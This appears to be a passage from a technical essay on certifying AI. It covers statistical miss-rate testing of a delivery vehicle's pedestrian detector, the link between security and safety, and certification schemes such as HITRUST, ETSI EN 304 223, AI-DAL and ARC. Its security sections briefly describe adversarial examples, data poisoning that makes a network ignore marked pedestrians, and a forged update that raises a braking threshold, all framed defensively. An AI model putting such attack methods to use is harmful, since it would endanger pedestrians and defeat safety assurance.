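The figure of 30,000 encounters depends on four assumptions, none of which is quite true on a street: the encounters are typical of real use, they are independent of each other, the network stays the same, and someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

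What counts as typical depends on the *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each possible input in actual use. Bensalem and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the inputs that a network gets wrong. The total is its probability of failure on demand, the measure that IEC 61508 uses for a shut-off system. A network therefore has a different failure probability for each profile. Suppose the delivery vehicle's network misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 after dark. If 5% of the test encounters took place after dark, the overall miss rate is

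0.95 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 17,000

and the network is within its limit. In December, 40% of deliveries might take place after dark:

0.60 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.40 × 10⁻³ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 2,500

The same network is now four times over the limit, although it hasn't changed. Engineers call this change in the inputs *distribution shift*. Testers can correct for the darker evenings if they measured day and night separately, but not for something that was absent from the test, such as a new type of electric scooter. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, and they noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) recommends describing the operating conditions carefully and considering how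 long they are likely to stay stable. An attacker makes the calculation invalid by choosing inputs that the network gets wrong, however rare they are in ordinary traffic.

Images are the most obvious example of tests that are not independent. A camera that takes ten images a second collects 30,000 in 50 minutes, perhaps of only a few dozen people, and a network that misses a woman in a grey coat in one image will probably miss her in the next. The testers should therefore count encounters instead of images. But encounters on one street on one foggy morning also have a lot in common. If encounters go right or wrong in groups of ten, 30,000 of them provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones, and the testers can claim a miss rate of only 1 in 1,000.

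Updates undermine the assumption that the network stays the same. Engineers can easily replay the old recordings through a new version. But if they trained it on the pedestrians that the old version missed, the hardest test cases were in its training data, and the replay doesn't reliably show how well it would detect new pedestrians. They need new encounters to test it, and a manufacturer that updates its vehicles every month would need a new set every month.

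The last assumption is that people label the images correctly. If a labeller overlooks someone in dark clothes beside a hedge, and the network does too, the test doesn't record a miss. Suppose labellers catch 80% of the network's misses. A run of 30,000 encounters with no recorded misses then supports a miss rate of 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The difference is small, but the 80% is hard to establish, because finding the other 20% would take a better labeller. Bensalem and colleagues note that people sometimes give the same image different labels, in which case there may be no agreed right answer to test against.

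### From missed images to accidents

Engineers can convert a miss rate into an accident rate only by accounting for the rest of the system and its surroundings. Pai gives an example that starts from the acceptable risk and works back to a miss rate. In it, a system warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The hazard analysis rates a faulty or missing warning as minor because the pilots are also looking out for signs. A minor condition is allowed once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and gives the sign detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

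The detector looks at 12 images of each sign and confirms it if the network finds it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign only when the network fails on seven or more images. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is

Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This stays within the limit as long as p is below about 0.124, and Pai rounds the requirement down to 0.1. At that value the detector would miss about 1 sign in 20,000, even though its network misses 1 image in 10. He also calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent images to check the network's error rate closely enough, using a formula that he describes as pessimistic.

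The improvement from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20,000 depends on the images failing independently, and Pai acknowledges that they don't. Suppose one sign in ten has the sun behind it, and the network never recognises those signs. The network still misses 10% of images, as the requirement allows, but the detector misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai defends assuming independence to set requirements, but says engineers must not rely on it when they check whether a system meets them. This seems right, but it means the image-level figure can't replace a test of the whole detector. To show with 95% confidence that the detector meets its limit, that test would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs without a miss.

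For the delivery vehicle, a rough accident estimate needs three numbers: how often a pedestrian is in its path, how often the network misses one, and how often the person can't get out of the way. If these are twice an hour, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the rate is

2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour

or one every 50,000 hours. A thousand vehicles working ten hours a day would reach that in five days. In a fenced depot, where someone might cross the vehicle's path once in 1,000 hours, the same network would cause a collision about once in 100 million hours.

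Safety also depends on which pedestrians the network misses. A network that overlooks distant people but detects them a moment later may be safer than a more accurate one that misses children stepping out from between parked cars. False alarms matter too, because a network that reported a pedestrian in every image would never miss one but would make the car brake constantly, endangering cyclists behind it. Pai hasn't yet included false alarms in his method, which he says makes his requirements too optimistic.

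### A certificate with a number on it

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify AI systems on statistics of this kind. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to control risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation over which it applies, ε. The developer then tests whether the system stays within δ. The limit has to be set first because the test has no pass mark without it, and Levy and Perl regard setting it as a value judgement that engineers shouldn't make alone.

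The testing uses two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one image and makes many randomly altered copies of it, for example with glare or camera noise. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would be high enough to count as a failure. If they don't, it transforms them mathematically and checks again. gRoMA repeats this for many images from one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

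The bell curve lets testers estimate much smaller probabilities than they could by counting failures. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, and took less than 16 minutes where the exact method took hours. On text with typing errors, it estimated 94.44% robustness when the true figure was 94.61%. However, the scores in tests like this often failed the normality check, and the method's formal guarantee does not apply when they do.

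Their main example is an automatic emergency brake, for which they set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They call it a proof of concept and do not report a measured failure rate for any real brake. The earlier results don't provide one either, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is fine for a robustness of 94% but is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. Scores can also fit a bell curve well in the middle but depart from it at the far end, the only part that matters for such rare failures.

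The margin of error is also a problem. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the necessary number of images in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, but they don't give the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the inequality gives more than 2 × 10¹⁸ images. That is too many to test in practice, which is the same problem Butler and Finelli described.

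gRoMA starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it measures how easily glare or noise spoils a correct detection and leaves out the pedestrians whom the network missed to begin with. A network that never recognises wheelchair users could get a good score, because none of their images would enter the calculation. Levy and Perl also exclude attackers, and say the certified rate becomes invalid if conditions move outside the tested range. The proposal is more convincing as an argument for publishing a limit before testing starts than as a way to prove that a brake meets 10⁻⁹.

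### Statistics as certification evidence

Some certification companies have begun to use statistical tests of AI. In 2026, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, announced an arrangement with QuantPi, a software firm that grew out of a German research centre for information security. QuantPi tests an AI system without access to its parameters or training data and reports the results with confidence limits. Manufacturers can submit these results as evidence in a conformity assessment. The companies are starting with robots and other machines, where EU law is tightening the requirements for AI that performs safety functions.

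QuantPi's chief executive describes the arrangement as formal recognition of the company's evidence by a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. This account comes entirely from the two companies. Their announcement doesn't include a pass mark, a sample size or the results of a completed assessment, so outsiders can't yet judge how demanding the tests are. The companies also describe QuantPi's quality management as "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, a weaker claim than accreditation.

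TÜV AUSTRIA describes a similar scheme of its own, with risk-based minimum requirements and statistical tests on independent data. Independent data address one of the weaknesses above, because a developer can't have trained the network on images it never had. But even if a test report on the delivery vehicle gave a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the certifier would still have to compare the test images with the vehicle's actual routes.

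## Must security be validated before safety is certified?

A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to the network the engineers tested and the pedestrians it happened to encounter. An attacker can alter the software or choose what the camera records, so whoever certifies the delivery vehicle as safe needs evidence about attacks first. But the security team needs the hazard analysis to tell which attacks would hurt anyone, so it can't finish before the safety work starts.

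### Why a failure rate gives no bound against attack

Someone who knows an input that the network gets wrong and can stage it on a street can make a failure there almost certain, no matter how low the measured miss rate is.

Finding such an input may take no more work than the test did. Suppose the network is exactly at its limit, with a miss probability p of 1 in 10,000, and an attacker has a copy of it. If the attacker tries k randomly chosen encounters, the chance of finding at least one miss is

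1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 encounters. That is also the number of encounters without a miss that the testers needed to support the limit. A network ten times better would force the attacker to try 300,000. With one image per encounter, a computer that processes a hundred images a second gets through them in 50 minutes.

Real attackers can target a model's weaknesses instead of searching at random. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) describes adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, often imperceptible changes that reliably deceive accurate models. Attackers can also use images that would never occur in ordinary traffic. But the attack has to work on a real street, where the light and camera angle vary, so an image that fools the network on a computer may not fool the vehicle.

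The difficulty also depends on what the attacker knows. Security engineers record their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, goals, abilities and access in a *threat model*. Tallam distinguishes attackers who know everything about a model, including its parameters and training data, from those who know part of it and those who can only observe its inputs and outputs. A security test depends on its threat model much as a dependability test depends on its operational profile. If the testers assumed that nobody could copy the network, their results no longer apply once someone can copy it from a working computer taken out of a scrapped vehicle.

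Attackers can also interfere before the vehicle reaches the street. In *data poisoning*, they add or alter training examples so that the network learns something wrong, such as ignoring people who carry a certain symbol. If nobody in the test encounters carries the symbol, the network can pass without missing anyone. If attackers alter the test data, the measured miss rate may itself be wrong.

### A forged update

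Zhao's example from the first section, in which an attacker gets past the signature check on a vehicle's update link, shows how tampering affects a safety case. Suppose the network gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a pedestrian, and the vehicle brakes when the score is 0.5 or higher. The testers ran 30,000 encounters at this threshold without a miss. The encounters were typical and independent, and the labels were correct, so the dependability evidence is sound.

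The attacker then installs a file that raises the threshold to 0.9. If 3% of pedestrians score between 0.5 and 0.9, the vehicle no longer brakes for them, and its miss rate is 300 times the limit. With the previous section's figures of two encounters an hour and one person in ten who can't get out of the way, the collision rate becomes

2 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.006 per hour

or one every 167 hours. A thousand vehicles working ten hours a day would have 60 collisions a day, compared with one every five days for a fleet at the limit.

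The dependability report is still accurate. The network has the same weights and gives each image the same score as before. But the vehicle no longer uses the threshold the testers used, so the report doesn't support the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians often enough. Another 30,000 encounters in the laboratory wouldn't help. Zhao proposes that reviewers ask for a threat model, evidence about signature verification and security controls on the supply chain. For this attack, the manufacturer would also have to show that the vehicle checks the small file containing the threshold as strictly as it checks the weights.

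An assessor can't reliably include the attack in the miss rate, because nobody can measure how much of the time an attacker will be in control. Suppose the untampered vehicle misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000, half the allowed rate. The average then stays within the limit as long as the forged threshold is active for less than about 0.17% of operating time, or about six hours a year for a vehicle that runs ten hours a day. But attacks don't arrive at a steady rate, and one forged update can reach the whole fleet on the same night. Assessors therefore have to judge security mainly from the design, how people handle keys and updates, and the results of attempted attacks.

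Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud summed up this dependence in 2013 with the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Their approach, *security-informed safety*, starts from a structured safety case and examines how security problems affect it. Zhao takes the slogan to mean that a security problem can defeat a safety argument, and cites later guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security. This is a good reason to require the security evidence before anyone signs the safety certificate, but it doesn't settle when each kind of work should begin.

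### Why security can't simply go first

Tallam, who works at a security company and at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to make security a prerequisite for safety, transparency and accountability, mainly because an attacker can manipulate even a system carefully designed to respect human values. This supports starting security work early, but Tallam also describes AI security as a continuous process of evaluation and improvement, so it can't be a stage that ends before the next one begins.

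The security team also has to know what to protect. Tallam's list of attacks includes copying a model by querying it many times, and working out whether a particular record was in the training data. On the delivery vehicle, these attacks could cost the manufacturer money or invade someone's privacy, but they wouldn't directly injure a pedestrian. Without a hazard analysis showing that a threshold in a small configuration file affects whether the vehicle brakes, the team might think the file matters less than a database of customers' addresses.

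Security controls can also create hazards. If authenticating each braking message takes 50 milliseconds, a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres per hour goes another 40 centimetres before it starts to brake. If an expired digital certificate makes the braking program reject messages from the vehicle's own camera, the vehicle may stop on a level crossing. Safety engineers have to analyse these controls like any other part of the design, which they can't do until the security engineers have chosen them.

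Some security measures change the network itself. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model aggressively to resist attacks might make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. This training also changes the weights, so the count of 30,000 encounters has to start again. The final dependability test should therefore come after the security measures that change the network.

Safety measures can give attackers a way in. Zhao's examples are remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and update channels, all of which can help keep a vehicle safe. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which attackers exploit a known safety flaw, developers fix it, and the fix introduces a new vulnerability. Some security tests also need safety precautions. Testers who interfere with a moving vehicle's brakes should know beforehand whom they could hurt, and some tests of AI agents have reached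 real systems by mistake.

Even a thorough security validation goes out of date. Researchers may find a flaw in the signature software a month after certification, even if nobody has changed the vehicle. A pump wears out gradually, but security can weaken in a day if someone publishes a tool for an attack that only a few specialists could carry out before.

### Two teams that exchange information

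When safety and security teams need each other's results, Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) keeps the two processes fairly independent and has them exchange information at set points, instead of merging the teams. It does so because the two professions work differently. Safety engineers often work with failure rates, while security engineers assume an opponent who reacts to what they do. In Zhao's account of SSAF, joint assurance is difficult partly because the professions differ in their processes, information, language and philosophy. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s, and considers the two disciplines poorly integrated even though engineers have long known that security flaws can affect safety.

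For the delivery vehicle, the exchanges might go like this:

1. The safety team finishes its first hazard analysis and tells the security team that failing to brake could kill someone, and which components could cause it.
2. The security team looks for ways to attack those components and reports that a forged update could raise the detection threshold.
3. The safety team adds a radar that triggers the brakes whenever something is very close, whatever the network reports.
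4. The security team checks whether the same forged update could switch off the radar.
5. Before the certification decision, both teams compare the attacks and failures that remain possible.

The teams repeat the exchange when someone discovers a new vulnerability or changes the vehicle. Neither discipline has to come first, but the approach works only if each team knows what the other needs. If the safety team lists the network but omits the file containing its threshold, the security team may never look at that file, and both teams could complete every scheduled exchange without noticing the omission.

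Aviation has a similar arrangement in DO-326A/ED-202A, the airworthiness security process published by RTCA and EUROCAE, the bodies behind DO-178C. It covers deliberate, unauthorised electronic interference that could affect an aircraft's safety. Security engineers use the safety assessment to determine how severe an attack's consequences would be. For the autopilot, the safety engineers have already rated the severity of an uncommanded pitch down, so the security engineers investigate whether anyone could cause one, perhaps through the equipment that mechanics use to load new software. They assess how well the aircraft's defences would stop the attack, add protection where the risk is too high, and test it. The manufacturer agrees a plan for this work with the authority, as it does for the software, and the results go back into the safety assessment.

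Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity alongside ISO 26262 for malfunctions. Zhao notes that ISO/SAE 21434 covers a vehicle's whole life, from concept to decommissioning. Its central step is a threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what an attacker might target and rate the possible damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They then identify possible attack paths, judge how feasible each one is, and combine feasibility with damage to get a risk rating. They take the injury scale from ISO 26262, whose current edition also requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and cybersecurity staff.

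One ISO 26262 rating measures how often the vehicle is in a dangerous situation. This rating is less useful for assessing attacks than malfunctions, because an attacker can wait for a rare situation, such as children leaving school, while a random fault is unlikely to coincide with one.

For industrial plants, IEC TR 63069 explains how to use the functional safety standard IEC 61508 together with IEC 62443, a series on the security of control systems. It recommends that engineers evaluate safety functions on the assumption that the security measures around them work. The safety team for the chemical tank in the second section could therefore calculate how often the shut-off fails without estimating how often someone hacks it. The calculation applies to the real plant only if the security team can justify the assumption, so the plant's owner needs both the calculation and the justification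 before relying on the shut-off, though engineers can produce them in parallel. IEC TR 63069 also advises engineers to make sure that safety measures don't weaken security and that the two sets of measures don't conflict. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

### What a security certificate covers

A manufacturer could also buy components that already have security certificates. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT products, the developer first writes a *security target*, which describes the product, the threats it should resist, its security functions and the assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a certification body issues the certificate. Many certificates give an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more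 rigorously, not that the product has more security functions or that nobody will find a vulnerability. The certificate applies only to the evaluated version and configuration.

FIPS 140-3 is a narrower US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and checks signatures. Laboratories test a module against one of four levels, and the American and Canadian governments run the programme that validates the results. The higher levels include stronger protection against physical tampering. A validated module meets the standard when used in its approved mode, but the validation doesn't cover the product around it, so a vehicle could contain a validated module and still install updates without using the module to check them.

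Suppose the delivery vehicle has a validated cryptographic module inside an update computer with a Common Criteria certificate. Thieves steal the manufacturer's signing key and use it to sign the file containing the forged threshold. The module correctly confirms the signature, and the vehicle installs the file. Both certificates may still be valid, because the security target could assume that the manufacturer keeps its keys secret. Neither certificate covers how many pedestrians the network misses or what happens when it misses one. EU law lets some cybersecurity certificates count towards an AI system's conformity, but only for its cybersecurity requirements.

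*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) proposes security levels based on harm, adapted from aviation's levels A to E. Cox wrote it for the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security. Assessors assign a level according to what would happen if the AI system failed completely, regardless of how likely an attack is or which attack might cause the failure.

| AI-DAL level | Consequences of failure | Possible case in a delivery company |
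|---|---|---|
| A | Physical harm to people, or mass disruption of society | The vehicle hits a pedestrian |
| B | Significant economic, social or emotional harm, or failure of a larger critical system | A hospital's blood deliveries stop |
| C | Lesser economic, social or emotional harm, or failure of a larger non-critical system | A fraud filter blocks honest customers' refunds |
| D | Inconvenience, or costs such as a stolen model | The parcel-tracking chatbot goes offline |
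| E | None | A demonstration that nobody relies on |

Ignoring likelihood makes some sense for attacks, whose probability nobody can measure. It also means that Cox's security scheme begins with an analysis of harm, much like the functional hazard assessment for an airplane. But Cox's level A includes any physical harm, while aviation generally reserves level A for failures that would kill several people. A slow robot that could bruise an ankle therefore gets the same level as a system whose failure could cause the financial system to collapse. That could be expensive, since Cox cites estimates that safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software.

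The larger gap is that AI-DAL, unlike DO-178C, doesn't specify what a developer must do at each level. It requires a certification plan and documents showing that the developer met the requirements for the relevant level, but Cox leaves those requirements to later work. Until they are defined, AI-DAL can be used to grade systems but not to certify them.

### An AI certificate with a prerequisite

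HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, already makes some certificates depend on others. HITRUST (2024) announced two AI security certifications, ai1 and ai2. A company can get ai1 only together with one of HITRUST's two lighter general certifications, e1 and i1, and ai2 only together with the more demanding r2. According to HITRUST's *Up to 44 added requirements*, assessors can't assess the AI requirements in isolation, so the company adds them to a general assessment, which for e1 already has 44 requirements.

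A company needs an average score of at least 83 on the AI requirements to pass ai1, or 62 to pass ai2. ai2 is no easier despite its lower threshold, because r2 assessors also score written policies and procedures. If the company passes the AI part but fails the general part, HITRUST issues a report on the AI part but no certificate. If it fails only the AI part, it still gets the general certificate. Companies with r2 have an interim assessment within a year of certification, and if they lose r2 as a result, HITRUST also revokes ai2.

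These rules still seem to be in force. *HITRUST CSF v11.8.0 Adds AI And Compliance Mappings*, an article by the security consultancy Bright Defense, gives the same thresholds and the same dependence for the version of the requirements that new e1 and i1 assessments have had to use since May 2026.

This is a real prerequisite, but it doesn't create two stages, because assessors can examine the general controls and the AI controls during the same assessment, and HITRUST decides on both at the end. The prerequisite connects layers of a system. The AI certification covers the AI application and the platform that runs the model, and the general assessment must cover the ordinary IT infrastructure beneath them. This seems sensible, since filters against malicious prompts are of little use if an intruder can log in to the server and turn them off.

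The scheme covers only security. It is open to organisations that provide an AI product or service already in operation, and HITRUST doesn't certify the development of a model. The delivery company might use it for the servers that plan routes and send out updates. A certificate would give some confidence that outsiders can't easily take over those servers, but it would be no evidence that the network detects pedestrians or that the vehicle stops in time.

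HITRUST is also changing its requirements as attackers begin to use AI. It has asked for comments on proposed changes to its general certifications in areas such as finding vulnerabilities promptly, monitoring, and responding to incidents. A company that passed under the old requirements might therefore have to do more when it renews.

### A European baseline

A broader set of security requirements comes from ETSI, a European standards organisation. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, became a European standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard's 13 principles run from the design of a model to its disposal. They apply before there is a model to test, because a company deciding whether to create an AI system has to document the security risks along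 with the problem it wants to solve.

Developers must test every model and system for security before releasing it, and the companies that deploy a system must test it again. ETSI recommends independent testers but doesn't require them. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. The delivery vehicle would probably need new security tests each time the manufacturer retrains the network, along with the dependability tests that retraining already requires.

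The ETSI standard requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, for the model components they supply to others, so that recipients can check that the components are authentic. For changes to a model's configuration, it only recommends an audit log. A manufacturer that hashed only the weights wouldn't detect the forged threshold by checking hashes, but the standard also has a general requirement to authenticate and secure AI assets, which ought to cover the threshold file.

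ETSI largely lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Operators choose security controls partly by cost and in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". That may be reasonable when the company would bear the loss. For a vehicle that could kill a pedestrian, it is a much weaker rule than aviation's, where the authority sets the limit and the manufacturer must meet it. A certifier could accept compliance with ETSI's standard as part of the security evidence, but would still need to compare the remaining risk with a limit from the hazard analysis.

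ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a way to support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act. Assessors also need an agreed method for checking compliance, because without one they could reasonably disagree about how much testing is enough. ETSI planned to provide this method in a separate specification, TS 104 216. An industry account carried by Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, described the specification in January 2026 as still in development.

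Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, covers systems that keep changing. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026), it replaces occasional audits with repeated cycles in which software collects evidence such as logs and test results, compares it with limits the organisation set in advance, and updates the system's conformity status. A cycle can start on a schedule or after an event such as a model update or unusual behaviour. For example, one could start if the delivery fleet suddenly braked for 3% fewer pedestrians, but by then the vehicles would already have failed to brake for some people.

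## Which proposals certify AI in layers, from the model to the whole system?

Mohseni and colleagues place dependability at the level of the unit, safety at the level of the system and security at both. They define these terms without setting an order of work, and their definitions don't fit well with a certification scheme that tests the network, then its resistance to attack, then the vehicle. If security belongs to both levels, testers have to attack the network by itself and later attack the vehicle that contains it, so security can't be a single stage in the middle.

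No published scheme seems to prescribe dependability, security and safety tests in exactly that order, though an obscure one may exist. Mohseni and colleagues describe one approach that starts with safety. Researchers had divided the development of a learned model into data management, training, verification and deployment. Hawkins and colleagues added two steps, deciding what the safety assurance must cover and deriving safety requirements for the model. The system's hazard analysis then determines what the model must achieve, much as it does for aircraft software. Other proposals do work through layers, but some put the AI model first and others put it last.

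### Three approvals for one robot

*ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance; Eide and Holt, 2026) comes closest to a sequence that runs from the model to the whole system. Eide and Holt mainly argue that a robot's ability to do a task doesn't give it permission to do it. A robot that can carry a tray down a corridor may still be unsuitable for a particular care home, so they want three separate approvals. They work for Wybe Labs, a company in Norway and the United States that also wrote the second and third layers and would presumably benefit if regulators adopted them.

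In the first layer, an AI laboratory or a benchmark consortium uses ASIMOV-Agentic, a Google DeepMind benchmark of physical safety, to test the exact version of the AI model that will control the robot. The benchmark measures the share of scenarios in which the model breaks a constraint, such as a limit on force. For a robot that delivers meals in a care home, Eide and Holt propose a maximum of 15%. That may be hard to achieve. In ASIMOV-2.0, a related benchmark from 2025, every major model tested, including GPT-5, broke constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to reason about the robot's body, physics and images together. Newer models may do better.

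A violation rate of 15% isn't comparable to a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. The violations happen in test scenarios, and nobody has established how often similar situations arise in a care home, so the benchmark score can't be converted into an accident rate.

A model that passes can go on to the second layer, but the robot still can't start work. Eide and Holt call a pass necessary but not sufficient because the score applies only to situations like those in the benchmark. The test also leaves out the errors that can build up in a real robot's sensors and motors, and it doesn't show how the robot performs over a several-hour shift.

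The second layer tests the complete robot. An independent accredited body scores it on the eight dimensions of the Cognitive Robotics Accreditation Benchmarks (CRAB), which include awareness of its surroundings, planning and recovery from errors. In the healthcare version, two dimensions count double and have minimum scores: how well the robot stays within its authority, and how well people can follow its decisions. If a resident asks for insulin, for example, the robot should decline, alert the nursing staff and record the request, without distressing the resident. The scores form a profile that limits what the third layer may permit.

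The third layer, Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA), gives one robot permission to do one kind of task at one site. The site's operator and a named responsible person decide how independently the robot may work, within limits that depend on how close its contact with people is. A robot that physically helps residents needs live supervision, however well it scored in the second layer. The same robot could be allowed more independence in a warehouse than in a care home.

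Eide and Holt illustrate this with an invented meal-delivery robot. It scores 920 for staying within its authority but only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, where the assessors in the example require 750. Its weighted average is 857, but under ARC a good average can't make up for a weak dimension. So the robot gets only a provisional permit to work under supervision, though it can earn more independence later. If it had missed the minimum for staying within its authority, it couldn't have received the healthcare certificate at all.

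To work more independently, the robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (one in 400). It must also follow its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved serious incidents. But if interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them at twice the limit still has a 41% chance of meeting the intervention condition. Even 400 hours without an intervention would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no more than 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing that the rate is within the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their thresholds are unvalidated proposals.

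The model tests come first, but they depend on information from the last layer. Eide and Holt want the benchmark scenarios to match where the robot will work and how close it will come to people, so somebody has to analyse the job and the site before testing the model.

The three layers don't include security. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a follow-up mainly about keeping a certificate valid as robots and their surroundings change, says that cybersecurity governance "may be required in parallel", depending on the deployment. Eide and Holt add that they don't claim the three layers are sufficient. But "may" seems too weak for any robot that receives software updates, since a forged update could invalidate its CRAB profile.

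The connections between the layers are also unfinished. Eide and Holt leave it to future work to set the rules for how a benchmark result would shape the CRAB tests and how a CRAB profile would limit a permit. They also haven't fully specified how assessors should score CRAB or how to check that different assessors would agree. Two accredited bodies could therefore give the same robot different profiles, with no way yet to tell which was right.

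### Guarantees that depend on one another

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer a more mathematical proposal for agents that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Their layers are checks that run while the agent works, though they want each check certified separately.

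In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, see how the residents are, bring water if they need it, and leave them alone during rest periods. The language model writes a plan, which goes through three layers:

1. The *user layer* checks the plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
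2. The *operational layer* checks whether the robot may act in the conditions it finds. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
3. The *functional layer* controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports this to the layers above and the robot makes a new plan.

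Each layer has a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. The operational layer assumes that the plan includes only authorised rooms, and the user layer guarantees this. The functional layer assumes that the robot is in permitted conditions, and the operational layer guarantees that. Since no guarantee about a language model is certain, each has a probability. The robot counts as safe when all three guarantees hold, and the chain rule of probability gives

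P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

where U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula is exact even if the layers tend to fail together.

A simpler rule for two layers follows from it. If G means that the lower layer's guarantee holds, then

P(failure) ≤ P(not G) + P(failure | G)

In words, the chance of failure is at most the chance that the lower guarantee doesn't hold, plus the chance of failure when it does hold. The rule assumes the worst case, in which every breach of the lower guarantee leads to a failure.

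In the delivery vehicle, the lower layer could be the network, guaranteed to report any pedestrian in the vehicle's path in time. The upper layer would be the braking system, whose certifier would assume that the report arrives. The table gives the highest rate at which the vehicle could fail to stop.

| Case | Network misses a pedestrian | Brakes fail after a report | Vehicle fails to stop, at most |
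|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Brakes 100 times better | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 9,999 |
| Network 10 times better | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Network 10 times worse | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

With the worst network, even perfect brakes would barely lower the limit, leaving it at 1 in 1,000. A perfect certificate for the fleet's operation would also leave it there if it relied on the same network. If testers support each of the two failure rates with 95% confidence, they can generally claim only 90% confidence in both together.

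Security would sit beneath both layers, because the network's miss rate applies only if the vehicle is running the software that engineers tested. If the security team could show only that tampering affects no more than 1 encounter in 100, engineers could not show a failure rate below about 1 in 100 for the vehicle, however good the network and brakes were. Since nobody can measure the probability of an attack that well, assessors have to assume there is no tampering, and the security team must justify that assumption.

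Besides improving the lower layer, engineers can make sure that the vehicle stays safe when the lower guarantee fails. Suppose a radar triggers the brakes for 99% of the pedestrians whom the worst network misses. The failure rate is then about

10⁻³ × 0.01 + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 91,000, as good as with a network 100 times better and no radar. This is the attraction of a guard, although someone must show that the radar really does catch that many.

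Bensalem and colleagues use much lower probabilities in their own illustration. They take 0.95 for the user layer, 0.94 for the operational layer when the user guarantee holds, and 0.96 for the functional layer when both hold:

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857

The robot would breach at least one guarantee in about one in seven tasks. If its sensors deteriorate and the middle figure drops to 0.783, the total drops to 0.714. Even perfect user and functional layers would then raise the total only to 0.783. An improvement in one layer can offset a small loss in another, but the total can never exceed the lowest figure. Bensalem and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that strengthening one layer can't compensate for a gap in another.

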